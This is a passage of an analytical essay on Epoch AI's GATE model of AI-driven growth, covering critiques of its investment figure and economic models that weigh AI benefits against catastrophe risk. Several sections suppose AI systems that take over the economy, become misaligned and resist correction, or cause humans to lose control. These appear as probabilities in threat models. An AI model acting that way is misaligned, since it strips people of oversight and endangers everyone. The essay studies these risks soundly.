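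That still leaves about $16 trillion, or roughly 40 times what the five companies spent. Halving the odds of full automation removes less than half of the investment, probably in part because the bad outcome is still very good. AI that stalls at 30 percent of tasks has already brought a burst of rapid growth, and an investor who expected it to stall at 12 percent would be much more cautious. The setting also covers just one kind of doubt, since the planner still knows how much compute each further task will take if AI can do it at all.

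Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with a third friction: people who lose their work to AI never take up other tasks. With all three frictions, the world economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their 20th-century peaks. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. They took this as a sign that the growth results are robust.

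They left these settings off by default because they didn't want to keep adding frictions until the model gave the answer they had in mind. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but it means the $25 trillion figure leaves out frictions they think exist. Including them lowers the figure by about a third.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons why people aren't investing $25 trillion. Investors may expect governments to restrict the use of AI or tax away unusually high profits. They may doubt that robots will be cheap enough to automate physical work. They may also dislike bets with unknown odds, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow the crowd. Depending on the explanation, the mistake could be in GATE, as with the doubts about robots, or in investors' judgment, as with following the crowd.

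In a later article on why growth in computing power may slow down, Epoch AI itself called the $25 trillion result dubious. It argued that when returns are so uncertain, investors will expand in stages. They might build ten times as much computing power, sell what it can do, and check the revenue before deciding whether to expand tenfold again. If they expanded a thousandfold at once and the returns didn't come, the losses would be ruinous.

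Larger stages also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years to build a large data center and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory from scratch. Each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the wait between planning a project and seeing what it earns. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but Epoch AI thought these delays would push the date back to about 2035. In GATE, building quickly costs more, but the model doesn't explicitly include a chain of waiting periods like this.

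This is probably the best of the explanations, because it accounts for the low spending without assuming that anyone is irrational. An investor who builds in stages does so to get information that GATE's default planner already has. But the companies' spending doesn't yet show the predicted slowdown. It rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 imply a rise of 98 percent. The estimated rise of 44 percent in 2027 would be the first sign of a slowdown.

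### The possibility that the model is wrong

Economists have mostly preferred the simpler explanation that GATE's numbers are wrong. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Seth Benzell described setting the compute needed for full automation to the highest value the online version allows. The world economy still grew by 10 percent in 2030. He thought a model like this should at least allow for a future in which AI doesn't take off. A model that gives rapid growth under every permitted setting provides little evidence about whether rapid growth will happen.

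Benzell also considered how the economy could grow 20 percent in 2027. He reasoned that even if AI could do any computer-based job tomorrow, perhaps only a quarter of work could be automated without new equipment, and companies would have to automate practically all of that quarter at once. There wouldn't be time to build machines for the rest. GATE avoids this problem because its digital workers don't need robots.

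His main complaint was about saving. The $25 trillion figure is essentially one imaginary household's decision to save a large part of its income. In reality, saving depends on how much governments borrow and on who receives the income. Workers and owners of capital may save different shares of their income, and full automation would shift a huge amount of income from workers to owners. Benzell had advised Epoch AI a year earlier to let users set the saving rate. That would have made GATE a better tool for exploring scenarios, but the model would no longer have calculated how much the planner would choose to invest.

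Benzell and his co-host, Andrey Fradkin, also discussed whether companies left to themselves would invest too little or too much. They may invest too little because they don't capture all the benefits of their research. But racing companies may also each pay for nearly the same training run, which would push investment too high. Benzell suggested dividing GATE's training figures by five to allow for five leading labs. Fradkin guessed that the uncaptured benefits have the larger effect, though neither had evidence for this. GATE has an optional setting for uncaptured benefits but doesn't account for duplicated training runs.

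They still thought the model was useful because it got technologists and economists to put their assumptions into the same equations. Benzell said that if the combined result looks silly, either some of the numbers are silly or people had better prepare for an explosion, and he suspected the problem was the numbers.

Replacing GATE with a more conventional model wouldn't necessarily make the results less extreme. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* puts AI that can do everything a person can do into a textbook growth model. It starts with 100 million AI workers, roughly the number of advanced AI chips Cunningham expected to exist in 2030, and assumes their number doubles every year. Before long, output is roughly doubling every year too. The extreme results seem to come mainly from assuming that AI can do all human work and that companies can keep making more of it, rather than from anything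 peculiar to GATE.

Models that don't make this assumption can give much smaller numbers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, and that displaced workers have to search for new jobs. It presents modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In GATE's default run, growth in 2027 is about 20 percentage points above its usual rate. Epoch AI's own researchers don't expect anything like that default run. On a podcast about AI in 2040, Epoch AI staff forecast growth of about 10 percent a year by 2035, which they joked would seem insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI people.

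### Working backward from the spending

Potlogea and Ho start with a model of what AI can do, calculate how much people should invest, and find that actual investment is too low. Wachter and Wachter instead assume that companies are investing sensibly and ask how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending.

In the model, companies keep building data centers until the next one would only break even. When AI capital becomes more productive, companies want proportionally more of it. They then have to build the missing capital within a few years, so investment surges. For the model to explain a rise in investment from $155 billion in 2022 to $1,090 billion in 2027, productivity in the AI sector has to increase by a factor of about 2.7.

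That is a huge increase, but it applies only to the AI sector. It adds a total of about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years. If both happen, the total reaches 58 percentage points by 2030, a little more than two years of growth at GATE's 23 percent. On this reading, companies are betting heavily on AI, but their spending doesn't imply that they expect anything close to GATE's default run.

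This argument assumes that the companies know what they are doing. An audience member raised this point in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026). Jessica Wachter agreed that she and her co-author had assumed it from the start, and said it would be a problem for their story if companies were investing just for the sake of investing. She defended the assumption by arguing that the largest American companies have allocated their capital quite well over the past 20 years or so. The host disagreed completely, citing Meta's spending on the metaverse.

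Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that spending reveals what companies believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. If companies are overbuilding, or spending early to shut out rivals in a race that only one of them can win, then the factor of 2.7 is too high. The estimated effect on GDP may also be too low, because Wachter and Wachter don't count any benefits that spread from AI companies to the rest of the economy.

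Neither approach can settle whether the world is investing too little in AI. Wachter and Wachter can't show that current spending is sensible, because they assume it is. Potlogea and Ho can treat the gap as evidence of underinvestment only if they trust GATE more than they trust investors, and they give several reasons to doubt GATE. Evidence from outside both models would help, such as whether AI companies' earnings rise enough to justify what they have already spent. Jessica Wachter said productivity has to reach the 2.7-fold mark by 2030.

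Windfall Trust also points out that Wachter and Wachter cover only the upside of AI. An investor who thought AI might destroy the companies building it would invest less than one who expected only a boom. GATE's planner does not account for that risk.

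## Which harms the model leaves out, and what that does to its policy tests

GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. They cover details as fine as how often AI chips fail and how much computation it takes to read printed characters, but none sets how likely AI is to hurt people or how badly it might.

### Where a catastrophe could enter the equations

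The most direct way to add a catastrophe to GATE would be to change what the planner maximizes, which is the household's discounted welfare over all future years. A modeler who thought the household might not survive would multiply each year's welfare by S(t), the probability that no catastrophe has happened by then:

∫₀^∞ S(t) × e^(−(β−g)t) × u(c(t)) dt, with S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

Here u is the formula that turns consumption into welfare, and h is the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is about 61 percent.

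The hazard rate would have to depend on something the planner controls, such as the size of the largest training run. A fixed hazard of 1 percent would have the same effect as raising the discount rate from 5 to 6 percent. The planner would care less about the future in general but would have no particular reason to be careful with AI.

This change would also require the modeler to choose the level of consumption at which life is no better than death, which Epoch AI never had to do. The welfare formula gives a score of zero when consumption equals 1, in whatever unit the modeler uses. As long as everyone survives, the unit has no effect on which plan is best. But if people can die and the years after their death score zero, then living at a consumption of 1 counts as no better than being dead, so the choice of unit matters.

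If 1 means today's consumption, life today is worth no more than death, and the planner would take almost any gamble for a chance of getting richer. If 1 means one dollar a year, life on $25,000 a year already scores 99 percent of the maximum, so the planner would accept at most about a 1 percent chance of death in return for unlimited consumption. To choose between these definitions, a modeler would need evidence of how much people value staying alive, and GATE's data includes none.

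Another option is to copy DICE, the climate model, and subtract damage from output:

Y = (1 − D) × A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

D is the share of output that AI-caused damage destroys. It would suit something like a cyberattack that shuts down power grids for a month, but it represents mass death poorly. Once AI can do every task and digital workers far outnumber people, output in GATE hardly depends on humans. If half the population died, output would barely fall, and each survivor could consume almost twice as much. GATE's welfare formula assumes a fixed rate of population growth, so the disaster would raise measured welfare unless the modeler changed that assumption too.

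The planner's budget could include lesser harms as a cost that rises with AI capability, such as the cost of guarding powerful systems against theft or cleaning up after accidents. GATE's budget includes neither this cost nor mitigation spending, which is money spent to lower the probability of catastrophe. So even a planner who knew of a danger could respond only by building less AI or building it later.

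Epoch AI's equations contain none of these terms. The model's technical paper lists every quantity that carries over from one year to the next and gives a rule for how each one changes. None of those rules lets AI systems shrink the workforce or destroy capital. Epoch AI's documentation for the online version gives the same rules.

The model comes closest to including a harm in its treatment of heat. Computers give off heat, and the technical paper warns that computing on a vast scale could harm the environment. Epoch AI therefore caps usable computation. It assumes that computers can use energy equal to at most 1 percent of the heat that Earth gives off, which allows 2 × 10^38 operations a year, or about 20 billion times the computing power available to run AI at the start. Extra chips become useless as computation approaches the cap, but the heat doesn't make anyone in the model worse off,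 so the planner never has to weigh more computation against a hotter planet.

### What Epoch AI lists as missing

The technical paper has a frank section on the model's limitations, which covers uncertainty in the parameters and then seven simplifications in the model's structure.

| What GATE leaves out or simplifies | What Epoch AI says about the effect |
|---|---|
| AI-driven progress in other technologies | The results may understate AI's effect on the economy |
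| The difference between cheaper AI and more capable AI | Automation could come earlier or later than predicted |
| Training data | Automation may come too early in the model |
| Retraining and job searches | The default may hide short-term unemployment, while the alternative setting may exaggerate disruption |
| Rival companies, market power and prices | The pace and pattern of AI progress may be wrong |
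| The difference between physical and mental work, and new kinds of jobs | Some commentators expect new jobs to prevent full automation |
| Other bottlenecks, such as laws that restrict the automation of legal work | These could slow growth |

Some of these are serious. For example, according to the technical paper, delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Full automation in GATE takes 10^36.5 effective operations. Even if software improves by the maximum 10,000-fold and longer running times contribute their full 300-fold, full automation still requires about 10^30 actual operations, which is within that range.

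But all seven are reasons why AI might arrive sooner or later than GATE predicts, or raise output by more or less. The launch page, *GATE*, adds another reason of this kind, the lack of robots. The limitations section doesn't mention misalignment, accidents or misuse, and neither do the technical paper's description of the model or its appendices. The paper cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how that company will handle catastrophic risks from its AI systems, but only to show that AI companies use the concept of effective compute.

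GATE has no rival companies, which also matters for safety, though Epoch AI discusses this only as a question of how AI progresses. The model's single planner has nobody to race against, and so no reason to release a system before testing it properly. Many people who worry about AI accidents worry that competition will push companies to do that. Adding a hazard rate to GATE without adding competition would leave out one of the main things that might raise that rate.

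GATE ignores superhuman AI, as Greenblatt complains, and this also makes it harder to add catastrophe risk to the model. The planner stops training once AI can do every task that people do, so a hazard rate tied to the largest training run would stop rising at that point. Yet in scenarios where humanity loses control, the cause is most often AI that outperforms people. A modeler would need a measure of capability beyond the human level, which GATE lacks.

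### Benefits to other people count, but harms don't

The R&D wedge is GATE's only setting for how AI research affects people outside the company that funds it. It covers benefits that the company doesn't capture, but not harms that it doesn't pay for.

Leaving out harms can reverse a model's policy advice. Suppose an extra dollar of research earns a company one dollar, so the company has no reason to spend more. If the research also brings other people four dollars of benefits, the company is spending too little, and a subsidy would help. But if it also exposes them to risks they would pay six dollars to avoid, the company is spending too much. In a model that includes the four dollars and omits the six, a subsidy will look beneficial, even though the estimate of the benefits is correct.

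Users can't fix this by raising the wedge. A higher wedge makes simulated investors spend less on research but doesn't change the best level of spending, whereas a harm would lower that level. The wedge can take values from 2 to 20. Switching it off is the same as setting it to 1, and investors would then see the full benefit of their research and spend what the planner would. Investors in GATE can therefore do too little research or the right amount, but never too much.

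(That description follows the technical paper, in which research turns out to be more productive than the investors expected. Epoch AI's documentation says that the wedge reduces the benefit to society as well. On that account research achieves less, but it still doesn't hurt anyone.)

The uncertainty setting has a similar slant. Investors can be unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, but the true limit is always the highest one they consider. In the documentation's example, they give full automation only a 20 percent chance, yet it always turns out to be possible. Investors who held back because of their doubts acted reasonably given what they knew, but they would have done better to spend more. The simulation never shows a future in which their caution leaves them better off.

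### Why a cap on AI can't raise welfare in GATE

The technical paper suggests that researchers use GATE to test policies. They could cap the size of training runs "to mimic regulatory constraints", or tax AI hardware to slow the growth of computing power, and see how automation changes. GATE is suited to that question, subject to the doubts about its numbers. But it can't show whether the policy is a good idea, because the standard version's assumptions already determine the answer.

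Let X be the set of all plans open to the planner, and let W(x) be the welfare that plan x produces. A cap on training removes some plans from X and adds none, so

the highest W(x) among plans within the cap ≤ the highest W(x) among all plans in X

The cap can't raise welfare, because it has no effect if the best plan stays within it and otherwise forces the planner to choose a worse plan. A tax on chips can't raise welfare either. If the government returns the money to the household, the original plan is still feasible, but the tax leads the planner to choose a different one. If the government wastes the money, the world has less to spend than before.

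Epoch AI uses the same reasoning when it checks its software against a cruder plan, which should never score higher than the unrestricted one. By that standard, if a user capped training runs and welfare went up, the result would indicate a bug.

(The argument has a gap when the R&D wedge is on. Investors then have mistaken beliefs about research, and a restriction might happen to offset the mistake. Any gain would come from better-timed spending, though, because there is still no danger to reduce.)

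DICE would produce equally one-sided results without its damage equation. Cutting emissions costs money, so if warming did no damage in the model, the best carbon tax would be zero however hot the planet became. That result wouldn't be evidence against a carbon tax, because it would follow from leaving out the damage.

Adding a hazard rate to GATE wouldn't by itself make a cap on training look useful. A planner who understood the danger would already limit training by the right amount, so a stricter limit would still reduce welfare. But the model could then be used to find how much caution is best. To estimate the value of a cap, a modeler would also need to include decision-makers who ignore part of the danger, such as companies that don't bear all the losses from a disaster. Epoch AI hopes to model competition between companies in future work, which may eventually solve that part of the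 problem.

What GATE can help estimate is the price of delay. On the rough calculation given earlier, getting full automation a year sooner is worth about $11 trillion today if it is ten years away. A cap that delayed it by a year would cost about the same. It would be worth having if

(reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × (loss if the catastrophe happens) > $11 trillion

Suppose the loss is only ten years of world output at its present level, or $1,100 trillion. To justify its cost, the cap would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. With a larger loss, a smaller reduction would be enough. GATE can help estimate the cost of the cap, but it contains nothing that would help estimate how much the cap would lower that probability or how large the loss would be.

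### Ben Golub's review

The economist Ben Golub raised the problem of uncounted harms in the review that Epoch AI published. He wrote that AI research can benefit others by spreading knowledge but also has negative externalities, including "the potential for the loss of control of weapons and biohazards" and political instability. The people who control research spending don't take into account the benefits or harms to others. His examples are closer to misuse and accidents than to AI systems pursuing their own goals, though he also refers to "AI risks" in general.

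As a remedy, Golub proposed studying wedges, meaning anything that pushes investment away from the planner's choice, such as a tax or a subsidy. Some wedges arise without government. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overspend on research early on to strengthen their claim to a future monopoly, as if they were subsidized. He also suggested looking at subsidies for making workers, rather than AI, more productive. He thought that economists would expect this kind of analysis, that it would be easy to add, and that it could have large effects on timelines. He called it the "lowest-hanging fruit" for anyone following up on the paper, partly because he expected policy debates to be one of GATE's main uses.

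He added, "as a side point", that it is "not obvious that R&D is underprovided in reality", because AI risks are bad for society and companies don't account for them. Slowing development may therefore be good for society. He said he might have missed a passage about this in the paper, but that the point was worth mentioning if there wasn't one.

Golub's claim is modest. He didn't say that companies do too much AI research, and he didn't estimate the harms. He described his concerns about externalities as next steps, and his only real disagreement with Epoch AI was over whether to think of AI labor as something an economy accumulates. Still, his side point undermines the usual reason for expecting companies to do too little research, which is sound if the effects on other people are good on balance. GATE assumes they are, while Golub thought this was unclear.

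Epoch AI seems to have acted on some of his other comments. He had cited an article by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs to support his worry about the fixed ρ, and the technical paper's limitations section includes the same worry and cites the same article. The section doesn't mention the harms, although one sentence would have met his request.

Greenblatt, the other reviewer, works on AI safety, but his written answers to Epoch AI's questions don't bring up harms either.

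### A qualification without a number

Three months after the launch, Potlogea and Ho acknowledged the harms in their parenthesis about weighing the case for more investment against AI's negative externalities. This concession is important because they accept that the harms could reduce the amount the world should invest.

They didn't say which externalities they meant, how large these might be, or how a reader should weigh them. None of the post's eleven footnotes returns to the subject. They did run simulations with the R&D wedge and with investors' doubts about automation, and gave a figure for how much the two together reduce investment.

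The GATE paper also leaves these harms out of its reasons why investors spend so much less than $25 trillion. It suggests that investors may expect regulation or special taxes, which governments might well impose because AI is dangerous, but it presents both as obstacles to making money from AI. Its discussion of criticism covers people who think GATE's growth is too fast and people who think it is too slow, but not people who think the growth might be dangerous.

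## What changes when AI can cause a catastrophe

A modeler weighing AI's benefits against the risk of catastrophe first has to decide what that risk depends on. An asteroid could kill everyone regardless of how much the world spends on chips, but a misaligned AI system can do so only if somebody builds it. The two risks therefore affect the best level of AI investment very differently.

### A danger that has nothing to do with AI

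A fixed yearly chance of extinction from something other than AI works like a higher discount rate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) includes any unavoidable extinction risk in its discount rate.

The effect on AI investment is small. Raising the discount rate from 5 to 6 percent lowers Potlogea and Ho's value for a one-year speed-up from $30 trillion to about $27 trillion.

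### A danger that grows with AI

If more AI raises the chance of extinction, every unit of AI investment adds an expected loss to the consumption that people give up to fund it. This expected loss is the added chance of extinction multiplied by the value of everything people would lose.

GATE has no figure for that value, because its household can't die. Economists can estimate it using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

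If a modeler fitted GATE's welfare formula to this ratio, keeping GATE's relative risk aversion of 1.45, the formula would treat life on about $2,200 a year as no better than death. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living, so the formula describes them badly. It may still be adequate for comparing today's average consumption with much higher consumption.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

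Jones imagines an AI technology that society can run for as many years as it likes. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a hazard rate δ (delta) of it killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, he has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximize

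e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u is the welfare from a year's consumption, with death scored as zero. Running the AI slightly longer adds welfare at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. It also loses welfare at the rate δ × u(c), because death would take away all of u(c). The planner should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

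u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio is about 6 in the United States today.

Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so the right side is 10. At the start, another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but brings a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption. That is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption, which is smaller than the gain, so the planner accepts the extra year. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them, so the value of being alive rises relative to consumption. The planner stops when that ratio reaches 10.

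How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, η. When η is 1 (log utility), the ratio rises by one point each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. Getting from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold rise, or 40 years of growth at 10 percent, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33 percent. For higher values of η, the planner stops when consumption has grown by a factor of

((g/δ + 1/(η−1)) / (6 + 1/(η−1)))^(1/(η−1))

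When η is 2, this is 11/7, or about 1.57, which takes only 4.5 years. The results for an η of 1.45, GATE's default, are a new calculation with the same formula.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.45 (new calculation) | 8.8 | 2.4 | 8.4% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2.4% |

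At a hazard of 2 percent, the right side falls to 5, which is below the ratio of 6, so the planner never runs the AI, whichever row of the table applies. The decision changes at a hazard of about 1.7 percent. A planner with log utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the hazard were 1 percent a year, but refuse to run the AI for even a day if it were 2 percent. Jones says he made both numbers up, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish between them.

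At a hazard of zero, g/δ is infinite and the planner never stops. This is the case that GATE covers.

The discount rate and the size of the population cancel out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally, but wealth does not. With η at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and would start the AI at any hazard below 4 percent. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they could disagree with richer people about AI even if both agreed on how dangerous it was.

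Jones mentions two omissions that would make the planner more cautious. The model leaves out safety work, which might lower the hazard and would then be a reason to wait. The planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, while many people think the first is much worse.

Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, raises a serious challenge from the other direction, citing studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income. In Jones's formula, those studies imply a relative risk aversion of only about 0.3 to 0.8. At any value in that range, and with a 1 percent hazard, the planner would never turn the AI off, so extinction would eventually be certain.

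Jones concentrates on values of 1 and above, as most macroeconomists do, and he finds the implications of lower values unappealing. That is a weak reason to reject a measurement. A better reason is that the studies cover incomes people have today, while the result depends on how much welfare people would get from consuming hundreds of times more than anyone does now. GATE's 1.45 is on the cautious side of this dispute, but it comes from evidence on how people spread consumption over time, which may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk they would accept.

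### When AI also saves lives

AI that can raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones compares a world without AI to one with it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, growth is faster and the death rate may halve. In this model, society risks catastrophe only once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept. Jones also tries an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

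| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.45 (new calculation) | 11% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When relative risk aversion is 2, even infinite consumption barely changes the planner's decision, because welfare has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Halving the death rate matters far more because it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

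The contrast grows when Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case with relative risk aversion at 2. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without medical gains, because the future that could be lost counts for more, but rises from 30 to 91 percent with them. The 91 percent figure depends partly on a constant birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and doubles everyone's lifespan, the acceptable risk is still 50 percent.

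These figures compare dangerous AI with no AI at all. If a safer system could find the same cures ten years later, the dangerous one would just bring them ten years sooner, and the planner should accept only a much smaller risk for that.

### A similar model that accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and get much more cautious answers. They assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over running the economy, because human decisions would otherwise slow growth down. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. After one, it grows by 5 to 40 percent a year, unless the AI is misaligned, in which case everyone dies immediately.

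The planner accepts at most a 0.28 percent chance of extinction when growth is 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent and relative risk aversion is 1.5. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 percent, but the table shows this is a slip.) The limit is 45 percent with log utility and about 0.001 percent with a relative risk aversion of 2. The latter is thousands of times lower than in Jones's second model.

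The two models use different growth and discount rates, but the gap comes mostly from the value they place on being alive. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, apparently because they set consumption at $47,000 a year and subsistence at one dollar. At a relative risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's models. Using six instead, with everything else unchanged, would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

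Six has better support because it comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. So the very low limits are weak evidence that a planner should refuse nearly all extinction risk. Many people put the danger above 16 percent, though, and on their estimates even a limit that high would rule out AI. In an illustrative calculation, Growiec and Prettner break the path to catastrophe into steps: AI that can do all human work arrives, it takes over, and it is either misaligned from the start or becomes misaligned later and resists correction. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent.

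Their planner accepts a higher risk of catastrophe if the catastrophe comes later. With the settings that gave 0.28 percent, the planner accepts a chance of about 1.2 percent that the AI kills everyone 50 years after the takeover, and even accepts certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after. This is because the planner discounts future welfare at 3 percent a year. At that rate, welfare 196 years from now counts for 0.28 percent as much as welfare today, so losing everything then is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

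### Waiting to find out how dangerous AI is

So far, the planner has known the size of the risk from the start. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman dropped that assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, first published in 2023. In their model, as Lashkari describes it, society decides how far to adopt a technology while still learning how likely a disaster is. According to Jones, they found that delaying adoption can be best when the benefits and costs are both large and the costs are hard to reverse.

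An example based on Jones's first model shows why. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent a year, and relative risk aversion is 2. If the planner has to decide now, the best choice is to run the AI for about five years. A planner who knew the hazard would run the AI indefinitely if it were zero and not at all if it were 2 percent, so five years is a mistake in both cases. If research will reveal the hazard within four years, a planner who discounts welfare at 5 percent does better to leave the AI off until it does.

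If people can learn about the danger only by using AI, they gain no information by waiting. A small, reversible trial would then be worth more than a pause or a full launch, provided that the trial can't cause the disaster. GATE leaves out catastrophe, so its planner has no danger to learn about.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

Speed can also make people safer. A ship that has to cross dangerous waters spends less time in them if it sails faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this idea to technology as a whole. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard per year at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. Adding up the hazard over all of history gives

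total hazard = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Doubling the speed halves the time humanity spends at each level, and so halves the danger there. Stopping forever at a level with any hazard makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

This argument depends on technology eventually becoming safe. If the hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. To explain why it might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society adopts dangerous technologies because it badly needs the output. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it gives up more for safety and the hazard starts to fall. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if relative risk aversion is above 1. Growth then has the further benefit of bringing the safer period closer.

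Their simulation sets today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 0.07 points for each year. An AI investment program that brought progress forward by a year but added more than 0.07 points of new risk would make survival less likely.

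Trammell and Aschenbrenner call new risk of that kind transition risk, which comes from developing a technology. They call the danger of living with the technology afterward state risk. Without safety policy, speed reduces transition risk only if doubling the pace of development less than doubles the hazard per year. If the hazard exactly doubles, speed makes no difference, since society faces twice the danger for half as long. They place Jones's model in this category, which explains why he asks how far to go with AI rather than how fast.

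If doubling the speed of development more than doubles the hazard, faster development is more dangerous. That could happen if safety teams had to check several new systems at once and did a worse job on each. Speed is more likely to help if a planner responds well to danger, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this result partly reflects a convenient assumption. Their equations assume that one safety measure protects against every experiment under way, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases might, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

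Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result doesn't apply directly to GATE's $25 trillion, because it concerns an acceleration of all technology together, including the technologies that protect people, while GATE's planner invests in AI in particular. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. They also assume that governments respond to the danger in the best way, and warn that bad policy could reverse the result.

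In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more precisely that some rate of technological growth minimizes total risk, and that this rate is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. But this doesn't show that AI progress today is below that rate. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, concludes that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely, but it also quotes a passage in which faster growth raises transition risk.

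### Takeoff models from 2026

Several models published in 2026 apply the same distinction to AI companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable AI and doing safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. Both figures are judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

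A risk this high corresponds to an average hazard of about 92 percent a year. In Jones's model, with a year of life worth six times consumption, the planner would not start unless consumption grew about 250-fold in a year.

In Gan's model, though, the company can change the risk. In one plan, it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the same path as before, but later. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is considerably less productive than Gan's central estimate. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

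Delay helps only if the time goes into safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also starts from a 75 percent risk, half of it state risk and half transition risk. If the company took three years instead of 18 months and learned nothing about safety in the extra time, the state risk would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 88 percent. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 percent. If the company did that research first and faced no risk while waiting, the chance would fall to about 39 percent. Whether delay helps therefore depends largely on how productive safety research is, which Gan says nobody knows.

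*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AI that matches humans. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings that AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on which side of a cutoff the companies are on. If the model is right, we can't tell from the amount of investment alone whether more would be dangerous.

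Gan's model can't produce a replacement for GATE's $25 trillion figure, because total computing power in the model grows at a fixed rate whatever anyone decides. It shows how dividing that computing power affects the risk, but not how much of it the world should buy.

### How much extra risk cancels a one-year speed-up

A rough calculation can still put the benefits in GATE and the danger on the same scale. The $10 million value of a statistical life is about 116 times American income per person, which Lashkari gives as $86,000. (The multiple of six that Jones uses is for one year of life and compares it with consumption, which is lower than income.) If people everywhere value their lives at 116 times their yearly income, everyone alive is together worth 116 times world output. With output at $110 trillion, GATE's starting value, that is about $12,800 trillion. The extra risk that would cancel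 a $30 trillion gain is

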